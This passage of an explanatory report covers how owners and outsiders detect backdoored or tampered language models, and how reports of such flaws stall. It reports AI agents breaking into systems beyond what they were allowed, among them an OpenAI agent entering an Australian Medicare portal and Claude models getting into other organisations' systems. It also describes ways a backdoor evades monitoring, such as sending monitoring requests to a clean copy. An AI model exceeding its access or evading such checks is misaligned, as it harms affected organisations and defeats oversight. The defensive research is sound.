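A customer without a trusted copy can compare an API with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages several samples from each of two periods and calculates:

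*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. To judge whether *S* is large, the method mixes the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates *S* for each split. If very few random splits give a value as large as the original *S*, a real change is likely.

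This method can detect a new backdoor without the trigger. Further training usually changes weights throughout the model, so it also slightly changes the response to "x". On small models, the method could detect the effect of a single fine-tuning step. Chauvin and colleagues compared it with two older approaches:

| Method | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
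|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67% | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 92% | $0.14 |

People stop running checks that cost too much. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, B3IT, that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make one of the two answers disappear. B3IT did about as well as log probability tracking, cost $2.20 a year, and found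 suitable prompts on 78% of 131 services.

Neither method can detect a backdoor that was already present when the customer took the first measurements. An attacker can also train a backdoor to leave next-word probabilities almost unchanged in normal use, as the model-comparison experiments showed. An attacker who controls the serving system might recognise the monitoring requests and send them to a clean copy of the model.

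### Telling an update from an attack

Providers change their models often, so most alarms will have an innocent cause. Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in a little over four months, or 0.86 per service per year of monitoring. B3IT found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog directly explained one of the eight, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

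Outsiders often cannot learn the cause of a suspected change in a model. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about such changes, two said they could not share details and two did not answer.

The pattern of unusual answers can help a little in telling secret rerouting from an ordinary change of settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the fact that a settings change, such as making word choice more random, tends to shift all the answers. If a provider secretly sends some requests to another model, most answers stay the same but a few look very unlikely. Customers can also compare providers of the same open-weight model. A change at only one of them suggests that the cause is in that provider's own system, though it could still be a routine update.

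An owner can investigate much more thoroughly by looking for an approved change at the time of the alarm and comparing the hashes of the served weights with the signed list. If the hashes match, the cause is probably in the prompt, software or hardware. If they don't match and nobody approved a change, the owner should assume tampering until it finds another explanation.

Tampering is hardest to detect inside an approved update, where the date fits and the hashes match because the company itself signed the altered version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each deployment, and that the log record what testing took place and how the model should behave. Engineers can then check whether the update changed anything else. For example, an update meant to shorten answers should not change how the model writes password checks.

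### What regular examinations achieve

Suppose an owner examines a model every *T* days, and each examination has a chance *q* of revealing the tampering. Deployment can fall anywhere between two examinations, so the first one comes after *T*/2 days on average. Discovery takes an average of 1/*q* examinations, which adds another 1/*q* − 1 intervals:

mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

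With quarterly examinations (*T* = 91) and a 30% chance of success each time, the mean delay is about 258 days.

| Examinations | Interval *T* | Chance *q* | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 91 days | 0.3 | 258 days |
| Twice as often | 45.5 days | 0.3 | 129 days |
| Quarterly, with twice the chance | 91 days | 0.6 | 106 days |
| Both improvements | 45.5 days | 0.6 | 53 days |

Doubling a check's chance of finding the compromise always shortens the average time to discovery more than doubling how often the check is run, by a quarter of the original interval between checks. This is because a better check fails fewer times before it succeeds, though the wait for the first check stays the same.

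Detection times again vary widely around the mean. With quarterly examinations and *q* = 0.3, 24% of cases would remain undiscovered after a year and 6% after two years. A model retired after six months would have had two examinations, with a 51% chance that at least one would reveal the tampering.

The formula assumes that each examination has an independent chance of finding the backdoor, which is false if they all have the same blind spot. Suppose a scanner always finds 30% of backdoors and never finds the rest, perhaps because it looks only for fixed phrases. The first examination finds the 30%, after about 46 days on average, and later ones find nothing. The mean delay across all the backdoors is then infinite, even with daily scans.

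Discovery also takes much longer on average when examinations are bad at finding some backdoors. If half of backdoors have a 55% chance of discovery at each examination and the other half have a 5% chance, the average chance is still 30%, but the mean delay rises from 258 days to 947.

Owners therefore gain more from using different examinations than from repeating the same one. Two methods that each find 30% of backdoors together find 51% if their misses are independent. Owners also need a realistic estimate of *q*, since scanners' success rates come mostly from tests on backdoors that researchers planted. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which outside security companies try to poison leading models. These exercises could provide a better estimate if the examiners didn't know what the attackers had done.

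### How widely people use these checks

Some large companies now sign models routinely. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The open-source security foundation OpenSSF reports in its *Case Study* (2025) that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the signing standard.

Fewer deployers seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing signature checks when servers download a model "remains manual", although Red Hat supplies a tool that can automate it. Model size is one obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current methods are too slow to check the largest models at every stage, as these can exceed a terabyte. A model also needs a new hash and signature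 each time it is converted.

Provenance records are much rarer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in the site's data fields, and a dataset's name reveals far less than a record of its history would. Most of these models are obscure, since fewer than 8% had a single "like", but the popular compressed models that Liu and Tsai examined also had incomplete records. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of the 198, but none recorded the software environment that produced the files.

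These figures cover public hubs and don't show how often the developers of closed-weight models check the weights they serve. Customers could learn that only from the developer or an independent review. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the protections they recommend slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

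## How outside reports reach the owner and what they achieve

People outside a company may notice that something is wrong with a model, but usually only the owner can examine the weights, training data and change logs together. So their reports have to reach someone inside who can act on them. Three arrangements carry information between owners and outsiders, and people often confuse them.

| Arrangement | When it operates | What it can shorten |
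|---|---|---|
| A channel for reports, such as a web form | Before or after anyone recognises the tampering | Time to discovery, or the delay between discovery and withdrawal |
| A duty to tell authorities or customers | After the owner knows of an incident | The time until others know |
| An outside reviewer with access | At any time | Time to discovery, if the reviewer gets evidence that could reveal tampering |

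A reporting channel shortens the time to discovery only when the owner still has to work out what is wrong. Suppose a user reports that a coding assistant keeps leaving out a password check, and the owner's engineers trace this to poisoned data. Without the report, the engineers might not have looked. If an outside researcher has already recognised the tampering, a good channel only gets the model withdrawn sooner.

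### Where people can send a report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent systems for reporting flaws in AI. Some belong to developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others belong to public incident databases or to bodies that coordinate fixes for security flaws, such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

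Many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one suited a given flaw. Each of the developers' four forms accepts reports only about that developer's systems, and three ask for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could lead to harm. Someone who has seen two strange answers can't easily tell whether they have found a vulnerability. Google's security programme sends complaints about a model's content to a separate channel.

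Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity matters most to insiders, since an employee who suspects that an executive ordered a change may not want to sign the report.

Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when competitors' models could have the same flaw. This is a serious problem when data has been poisoned, because several developers may have collected the same poisoned web page.

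The forms also differ in length, from 7 questions to 53. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, with at most an open text box for the rest.

FLARE-AI is the researchers' own reporting form. It has six required questions and up to 30 in total, suggests who should receive the report, and can send the same report to several organisations at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its development. It should save reporters time, but nobody has shown that it speeds up discovery. The researchers leave it to future work to measure how the form affects the number and handling of reports. They also leave to future work support for flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which are two of the ways a backdoor could reach many models. The form's opening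 questions cover harm, malicious use and child abuse material, but not whether the model's behaviour has recently changed.

### How one report can stall

In this invented case, a programmer at a shipping company uses a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The editor's maker is the deployer, and a large AI developer owns the model. Someone has poisoned the model so that it omits a security check from code that mentions the shipping company's name.

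| Day | What happens | Why the report stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The programmer sees the missing check and adds it | It looks like an ordinary mistake |
| 4 | It happens again, and the programmer presses thumbs-down | The rating carries no explanation |
| 6 | The programmer writes to the editor's maker | The support desk suggests rewording the request |
| 20 | The programmer sends the owner a security report | The security team does not accept reports of poor answers |
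| 27 | The programmer uses the owner's other form, with an example | The programmer has removed the company's name to protect confidential code |
| 35 | An engineer runs the example ten times and gets correct code | The owner closes the report |

The programmer removed the trigger along with the company's name, so the engineer's test was bound to find nothing wrong. The engineer could have avoided this by asking for the original text through a secure channel and running it on the model version the editor used on day 4.

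Reports about ordinary security flaws can fail in similar ways. According to *Make notifications great again*, a study of warnings to operators of misconfigured internet servers, senders may be unable to identify the right recipient. Recipients may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand the message, and these problems multiply as the number of messages grows.

The earlier example of a rare trigger assumed that the owner acts on one report in ten. A rate that low can arise even if no single step works very badly. Suppose half of all reports reach the right team, which reads 80% of them properly. Engineers can reproduce the problem in half of those cases, and they pass half of the reproduced cases to somebody who considers tampering:

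0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

If every report reached the right team, the rate would double, and the mean wait for action in that example would fall from 1,000 days to 500. The mean wait for the first report would still be 100 days.

### Experiments with warnings

Researchers have measured what warnings achieve by sending them to only some owners of vulnerable systems. One of the best tests followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes how a team including Zakir Durumeric scanned the internet about three weeks later. The team excluded devices that administrators probably could not repair, which left 212,805 vulnerable machines and 4,648 email addresses for the people responsible for them.

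The team emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Each message listed the contact's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a repair guide. After one day, 20.6% of the first group had begun repairs, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting for their email. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, a difference equal to about 290 of the 2,308 contacts in the first group. The second group caught up after getting its emails, and both groups reached around 57%.

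A contact counted as having begun repairs once one machine on its list was safe, so these percentages probably overstate how much was fixed. The experiment is still strong evidence that a warning can help even when the flaw is already widely known. All 17 contacts who answered a short survey had known about Heartbleed and done some repairs before the email arrived. Most often, they had missed the listed machines or did not control them directly. For these contacts, the list was probably the useful part of the email.

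More than 77% of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those that didn't reply had begun repairs after three weeks. An AI company that doesn't reply to an outside report may therefore still be acting on it.

Other experiments had weaker results. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign that sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications, of which only 2,064 (5.8%) reached their recipients. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. At that rate, at most about 830 reports were followed by a repair, and some of those owners would have made the repair anyway. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still exploitable. The improvement over the control group was statistically significant but marginal.

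In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested different ways of warning thousands of network operators about vulnerabilities: short and detailed emails, translations, and national security teams as go-betweens. Detailed emails sent directly to the operator worked best and significantly increased repairs. Most recipients still did nothing, many repairs were partial, and repeating the warning did not help. Because warnings kept having small effects, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a further experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why, reported in *Didn't You Hear Me?*.

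All these experiments concerned systems that were merely vulnerable, whereas a tampered model is more like an already hijacked website. Li also studied 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Owners cleaned up 43.4% of sites when Google only put a warning in its search results, 54.6% when browsers also warned visitors, and over 75% when Google contacted the owner directly. Google did not assign these warnings at random, and owners it could contact may have been more attentive anyway, so the message may not explain all of the difference.

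About 12% of the hijacked sites were hijacked again within 30 days. Li attributes this to many owners removing the symptoms without fixing the underlying weakness. Restoring an earlier version of a tampered model carries the same risk.

I expect reports about models to reach their recipients more often than these warnings did, because a large AI developer is much easier to find than the administrator of an obscure website. But I expect them to lead to repairs less often, because an administrator can test for Heartbleed quickly, while an engineer may spend weeks investigating a model's strange answer and find nothing. Warning everyone who deploys an open-weight model could be as hard as warning website owners, since they are just as scattered.

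### Tips about fraud

Tips are the most common way that corporate fraud is discovered. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds and internal audits exposed 15%. About a third of the tips came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers, so outside tips exposed roughly 15% of the frauds, about as many as internal audits did.

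The median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report, and 17 months at those without one. The hotline may not explain all of the six-month difference, because organisations that set one up probably take other precautions too, and ACFE found that each of the 18 controls it examined was associated with shorter frauds. The figures also include only frauds that were detected (right truncation), so a hotline that exposed some very old frauds would make the recorded durations at its organisation longer.

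Tips commonly exposed frauds, but not especially quickly. Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds overall, while those caught by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months. As with network intrusions, monitoring may have caught the cases that were easier to detect.

More than half of all tips came from employees. An AI company that wants to hear about tampering should therefore listen to its staff at least as closely as to its customers. Engineers, for example, can see unexplained changes to a dataset that users cannot see.

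### What the law requires after discovery

Incident reporting laws mostly apply once the owner knows something has happened. The table gives the main rules for developers of the most capable models as of December 2026.

| Rule | Tampering it covers | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | Serious security breaches, and tampering that causes serious harm | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for security breaches | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
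| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised changes to weights that result in death or injury, and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

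These rules leave out a good deal of tampering. Under California's wording, an owner that finds a backdoor before it injures anyone may not have to report it. It is also unclear whether poisoned training data counts as an unauthorised change to the weights, because the developer's own training process makes the change. The EU code's category of security breaches does not require injury, but an attacker who publishes poisoned text on an ordinary website may not have breached the developer's systems.

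If a deadline runs from when the owner reaches a conclusion, the owner has a reason to reach it slowly. An engineer might suspect a problem on 1 March, but if the owner doesn't make a formal finding until 1 May, a 72-hour deadline would expire on 4 May.

Two other provisions of California's law could shorten the time to discovery. The state's Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and large developers must let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

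### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows the difference between discovery and notice unusually clearly. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards on a question about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Nobody had tampered with the model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament.

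| Event | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has a record of the incident by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in, which it found during a review of billions of agent runs, and at least 29 more to tell the agency. A 72-hour duty to notify, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks but would not have shortened the time to discovery.

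The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and sat there for almost 36 hours until the daily check. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for the access and for its handling of the response.

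### Reviewers with access

An outside reviewer can look for problems the owner missed, but the owner decides how much the reviewer sees. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the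 public evidence suggested.

A customer could not have learned this about the monitoring. But people who read only a company's account of its models are very unlikely to find a backdoor that the company doesn't know about. The account also contains little about tampering. In the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section that METR reviewed is more than 60 pages long, and less than one page covers the claim that "deliberately engineered misalignment" poses a low risk.

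Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The review covered AI that speeds up AI research, so it did not test for tampering either. Testing for tampering would require at least as much access, including to the training data, the weights and the logs of who changed them.

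A company can discover an incident while preparing for an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in further transcripts it came across while collecting material for METR's review. That incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

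### Sharing warnings between owners

A discovery at one company could also help others discover compromised models sooner. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, where leading developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence about threats. Banking and other industries already have such centres.

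Suppose four developers train models on the same poisoned website, and each would take 400 days on average to discover the problem alone. If their chances of discovery are independent and constant over time, the first discovery comes after 100 days on average. If the other three developers receive a prompt warning, they could search their provenance records for the website and find the poison within days of the first discovery. Without a warning, the average discovery time across the four remains 400 days.

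The gain would be smaller if all four developers' checks had the same blind spots. A warning would be of little use to a developer that had kept no record of where its data came from, and it would not help against an insider who had altered only one company's model.

The proposed centre would connect leading developers with government agencies. Independent researchers and the many smaller companies that run open-weight models would still depend on public channels. Sharing the centre's warnings more widely would protect more of them, but would also make the attacker more likely to hear about the discovery and remove the evidence.

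## Why owners resist outside reports

Reporting forms, legal duties and shared warnings all depend on how an owner responds to a true report. The owner may not receive the report, or may disbelieve it, declare it out of scope, fix the problem silently or threaten the sender. "Resistance" here covers all five, including those nobody at the company intended.

| Response | Common cause | Unable or unwilling? | What it delays |
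|---|---|---|---|
| Not receiving the report | No published address, or a spam filter | Mostly unable | Discovery |
| Not believing it | Unknown sender, or a claim that is hard to check | Mostly unable | Discovery |
| Declaring it out of scope | Rules written for ordinary software flaws | Either | Discovery |
| Fixing silently | Fear of lawsuits and lost customers | Unwilling | Warnings to everyone else |
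| Threatening the reporter | Fear of exposure, or mistaking the reporter for an attacker | Mostly unwilling | This report and later ones |

A reporter often can't tell why an owner resists a report, because most of the possible reasons lead to no reply. The reason still matters when choosing a remedy, because a clearer reporting form can help an owner that didn't understand the problem but won't help one that would rather not know about it.

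### Lost and distrusted messages

In the website experiment by Stock and colleagues, 85% of the first emails to addresses beginning with "security@" bounced, although an internet standard reserves that name for security messages. Spam filters probably stopped many others. Recipients opened about 10% of the messages sent to sites whose email Google handled, compared with 37% for sites using providers other than Google and Microsoft.

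Only 15% to 26% of the owners known to have opened the email viewed the full report. Several owners suspected a scam, and one wrote that a link to an outside site "makes me immediately think it may be a phishing attempt". Some recipients did not pass the message on. The researchers later contacted owners who had viewed the report but not fixed the flaw. Of the 15 who replied, three knew nothing about the earlier message.

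Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to the owners of German websites whose visitor-tracking settings exposed them to legal liability. In a follow-up survey, 54 owners explained why they had still not corrected the setting. Twenty-two said they had not known about the problem, 20 had not known how to solve it, and 12 gave it no priority. This suggests that more owners were unable to fix the problem than unwilling, though those who had deliberately ignored the warning were unlikely to answer a survey from the people who sent it.

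The experiment itself gives better evidence that some owners were unwilling to act. About 30% corrected the setting within roughly a month when the message was only about privacy, and about 50% did when it also covered the law and possible fines. Since the threat of a fine doesn't make a setting easier to change, roughly a fifth of the owners seem to have been able to fix the problem but needed a stronger reason.

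*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* reports that owners trusted messages from a private citizen less than messages from computer scientists, but acted on them about as often. The researchers suggest that some owners feared the citizen was preparing legal action, but they did not test this.

Large AI developers have a different problem because they receive so many messages. Anthropic received complaints about its 2025 faults for weeks before it could tell them from the usual variation in feedback.

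### What AI companies agree to look at

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports of flaws. Of these companies, 64% had a channel for reports, and 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted the companies into three groups.

| Group | Companies | Approach to AI reports |
|---|---|---|
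| Proactive | 46 (17%) | State which AI problems they accept, or offer a separate address for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept reports of flaws without mentioning AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no channel at all, and 7 reject AI reports |

The label "restrictive" overstates how common refusal is, since only seven companies had written a rule against AI reports. Many of the other 96 may be young companies that don't yet have a security process. A company may also fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did. The study covers published policies, so it can show what a reporter could expect but not how companies treated the reports they received.

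The companies' rules on scope matter more for tampering than the overall percentages. Seven policies mentioned data poisoning, and six of them accepted reports about it. Of 22 mentions of harmful or insecure output, 12 were exclusions. These numbers are small, but they suggest a serious problem. A user who receives an insecure program can report only the output, even if poisoned data caused it. The same backdoor can therefore be in or out of scope depending on how much the reporter knows about what caused the output.

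Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five excluded results that researchers could not reproduce. Two said they could not fix the problem directly. This last reason may be sincere, but it leaves a company with no way to hear about faults it can fix only by withdrawing the model.

Leading developers also differ widely in their bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Of the nine compared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), four had no public programme, and Meta's covered only privacy and security. xAI's explicitly excluded model behaviour, although its chatbot Grok is the clearest known example of a widely used model being tampered with. Under that rule, a report describing only Grok's strange answers would have been out of scope.

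### Silent fixes and legal threats

Silent fixes are hard to count because a successful one leaves no public trace. Some bounty terms would make it easier to keep a fix silent. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic requires participants in its private programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's 2026 bounty for biological risks put all findings under one. Both companies have a good reason for secrecy, since the findings could help someone obtain dangerous biological information. If similar terms covered reports of tampering, they could prevent a researcher from warning other developers that had collected the same poisoned data.

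Evidence of threats comes mostly from individual cases. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits and legal threats against academics who studied computer security, and cease-and-desist letters to people who studied social media. Leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had also suspended good-faith researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), by three of the same researchers, describes this as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

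These accounts show that threats happen, but not how often. An experiment by Maass and colleagues gives a rough figure for website owners. The researchers sent almost 4,000 initial messages, and 19 recipients complained. Some of the 19 threatened legal action and at least one tried to bill the researchers for their time, but none sued. The rate of legal threats was therefore below 0.5%. In contrast, 260 recipients thanked the researchers.

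Even a low rate can discourage a person who has no lawyer. Maass and colleagues had legal experts on the team and called their help invaluable. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, says the policy also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

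In a tampering case, an account ban may do more harm than a lawsuit because it can cut off the reporter's access to the model just when they need to repeat a test.

### The case for caution

Owners have good reasons to be sceptical of outside reports. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports of bad answers a month, one of which concerns real tampering, and a proper investigation takes an engineer two days. Investigating them all would take 20,000 working days a month, or about 1,000 engineers working full time.

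Language models make this worse. Someone hoping for a reward can use one to generate a convincing report in seconds, with invented test results, but an engineer may still need days to check it. Only two of the companies in Piao and colleagues' study addressed researchers' use of AI, for example by asking them to disclose it, and a dishonest sender will ignore such a rule. An attacker could also send thousands of false reports to hide a true one.

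Many honest reports also describe behavior that engineers cannot reproduce. A model's output is partly random, so it may write one insecure program and then answer the same request correctly a hundred times. Withdrawing or retraining the model because of that one program would disrupt everyone who uses it, probably needlessly.

Some attackers announce themselves to demand money, so a security team has reason to be wary of a stranger who claims to know about a hidden flaw and asks about payment. HackerOne's definition of good faith excludes research done for extortion, but the owner may have to decide how to reply before it knows what the sender wants.

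Publicizing a flaw before it is repaired can also do harm. Stock and colleagues recall that in 2014, attackers used a flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, to plant backdoors on thousands of machines within seven hours of the flaw becoming public. A published trigger could be even easier to exploit, because anyone could copy the phrase into a request.

These arguments justify checking the most plausible reports first and keeping the details private for a time, but not threatening a reporter who acted in good faith or staying silent once the owner has confirmed and removed the tampering.

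### When a true report is unwelcome

Accepting a true report can be expensive. The owner may have to withdraw a model its customers depend on, and may lose those customers. If the model was poisoned during pre-training, retraining could mean repeating that stage, which is the most expensive one. Anyone harmed afterwards could use the owner's written confirmation to show that it knew about the problem.

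Some legal duties, such as New York's 72-hour deadline, also begin only when the owner reaches a conclusion. HackerOne notes that it is unclear what counts as a reportable data breach under privacy law, so an owner may worry that acknowledging a researcher's test means admitting to a breach.

Some invented figures show how these costs could affect a decision. Suppose that accepting the report costs the owner $50 million. Ignoring it costs nothing if the tampering never becomes public, and $150 million if it does. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected cost of ignoring the report is:

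*p* × $150 million

This is less than $50 million whenever *p* is below one in three. With a 20% chance of exposure, ignoring the report costs $30 million on average, so an owner who considers only money will ignore it. The incentive to ignore a report is strongest for backdoors with rare triggers, since other people are least likely to expose them. The calculation counts harm to users only when it costs the owner money through lawsuits or lost sales.

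An owner can delay acting on an outside report without anyone deciding to cover it up. A manager can ask for one more test, or give the investigation to a team that has no time for it. Volkswagen went further and misled regulators for more than a year.

### One strange output and no trigger

A backdoor report is especially easy to dismiss. A programmer who gets one insecure program from a model may suspect tampering without knowing what triggered the behavior. The programmer can't reproduce it or suggest a fix, and an untampered model could have written the same program.

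Bounty rules tend to require what this programmer lacks. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty programme for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). A report that hidden text can hijack an AI agent qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Flaws outside the listed categories may qualify if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports that the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended fixes.

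These are sensible rules for a flaw the researcher already understands. But a 50% threshold would exclude some backdoors even after someone had found the trigger. The length-based backdoor described earlier, for example, worked only about 40% of the time after retraining.

A failed attempt to reproduce the output can also seem more conclusive than it is. Suppose one in 1,000 reports of insecure code comes from a backdoor, and in half of those the reporter has removed the trigger from the example, perhaps to protect a client's name, so the engineer sees nothing wrong. Suppose half of the ordinary mistakes also fail to recur. A failed attempt is then equally likely with or without a backdoor. The chance of tampering is still one in 1,000 after the test, but the engineer will probably close the report.

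People who allege tampering may also lose credibility, because most such suspicions are wrong. In 2025 some users correctly noticed that Claude's answers had become worse, but wrongly concluded that Anthropic had secretly swapped the model. An owner who rejects such an explanation can also overlook the observation that prompted it.

### Protecting the reporter

A safe harbor is an owner's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Under the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure rules (the legal part) and not to suspend their accounts for testing (the technical part). To keep abusers from claiming the same protection, the company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

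Companies have only partly adopted safe harbors for outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. IBM's safe harbor, published the same month, covers research into security flaws, which may not include a model's odd answers. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe-harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others.

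In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own research programmes.

For detecting tampering, the technical promise not to cut off a researcher's access may be the more useful one. CrowdStrike sent DeepSeek R1 more than 30,000 requests to find a pattern in the insecure code the model wrote. It could do this freely because anyone can download the model. A researcher who sent as many odd requests to a closed model might look like an attacker and lose access before finding anything. But a safe harbor only protects the person who reports, and doesn't oblige the owner to believe the report or act on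 it.

Owners could also receive some protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. In the invented example, if accepting the report cost $25 million instead of $50 million, it would be cheaper than ignoring it at a 20% chance of exposure. The rules would have to specify whether an investigation prompted by an outsider's message counts as the company's own discovery. If it doesn't, owners would have a new reason to dismiss the message.

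### Bounties and intermediaries

Bounties give outsiders a reason to look, but the largest rewards are for other problems, such as jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute lists up to $35,000 from Anthropic for a new universal jailbreak and $25,000 from OpenAI for one that defeats its biological safeguards. A researcher can check within minutes whether a jailbreak works, but searching for an unknown backdoor trigger may take a great deal of computation, and the model may not have a backdoor at all.

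If a search costs $10,000 and has a 2% chance of success, the reward would have to be $500,000 for the researcher to break even. A $35,000 reward would be worth only $700 on average. Higher bounties would attract more worthless reports. Google's programme partly addresses this by paying 20% more for an exceptional report and 20% less for a poor one. An owner could also pay the costs of a few selected researchers whether or not they find anything, but it would then be choosing who examines its models.

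A neutral intermediary could ease distrust by verifying a reporter's identity without revealing it to the owner and by keeping confidential code private. It could also notice when people report similar problems in several companies' models. But Stock and colleagues avoided intermediaries in their website security experiment because many in earlier studies had not forwarded the warnings they received.

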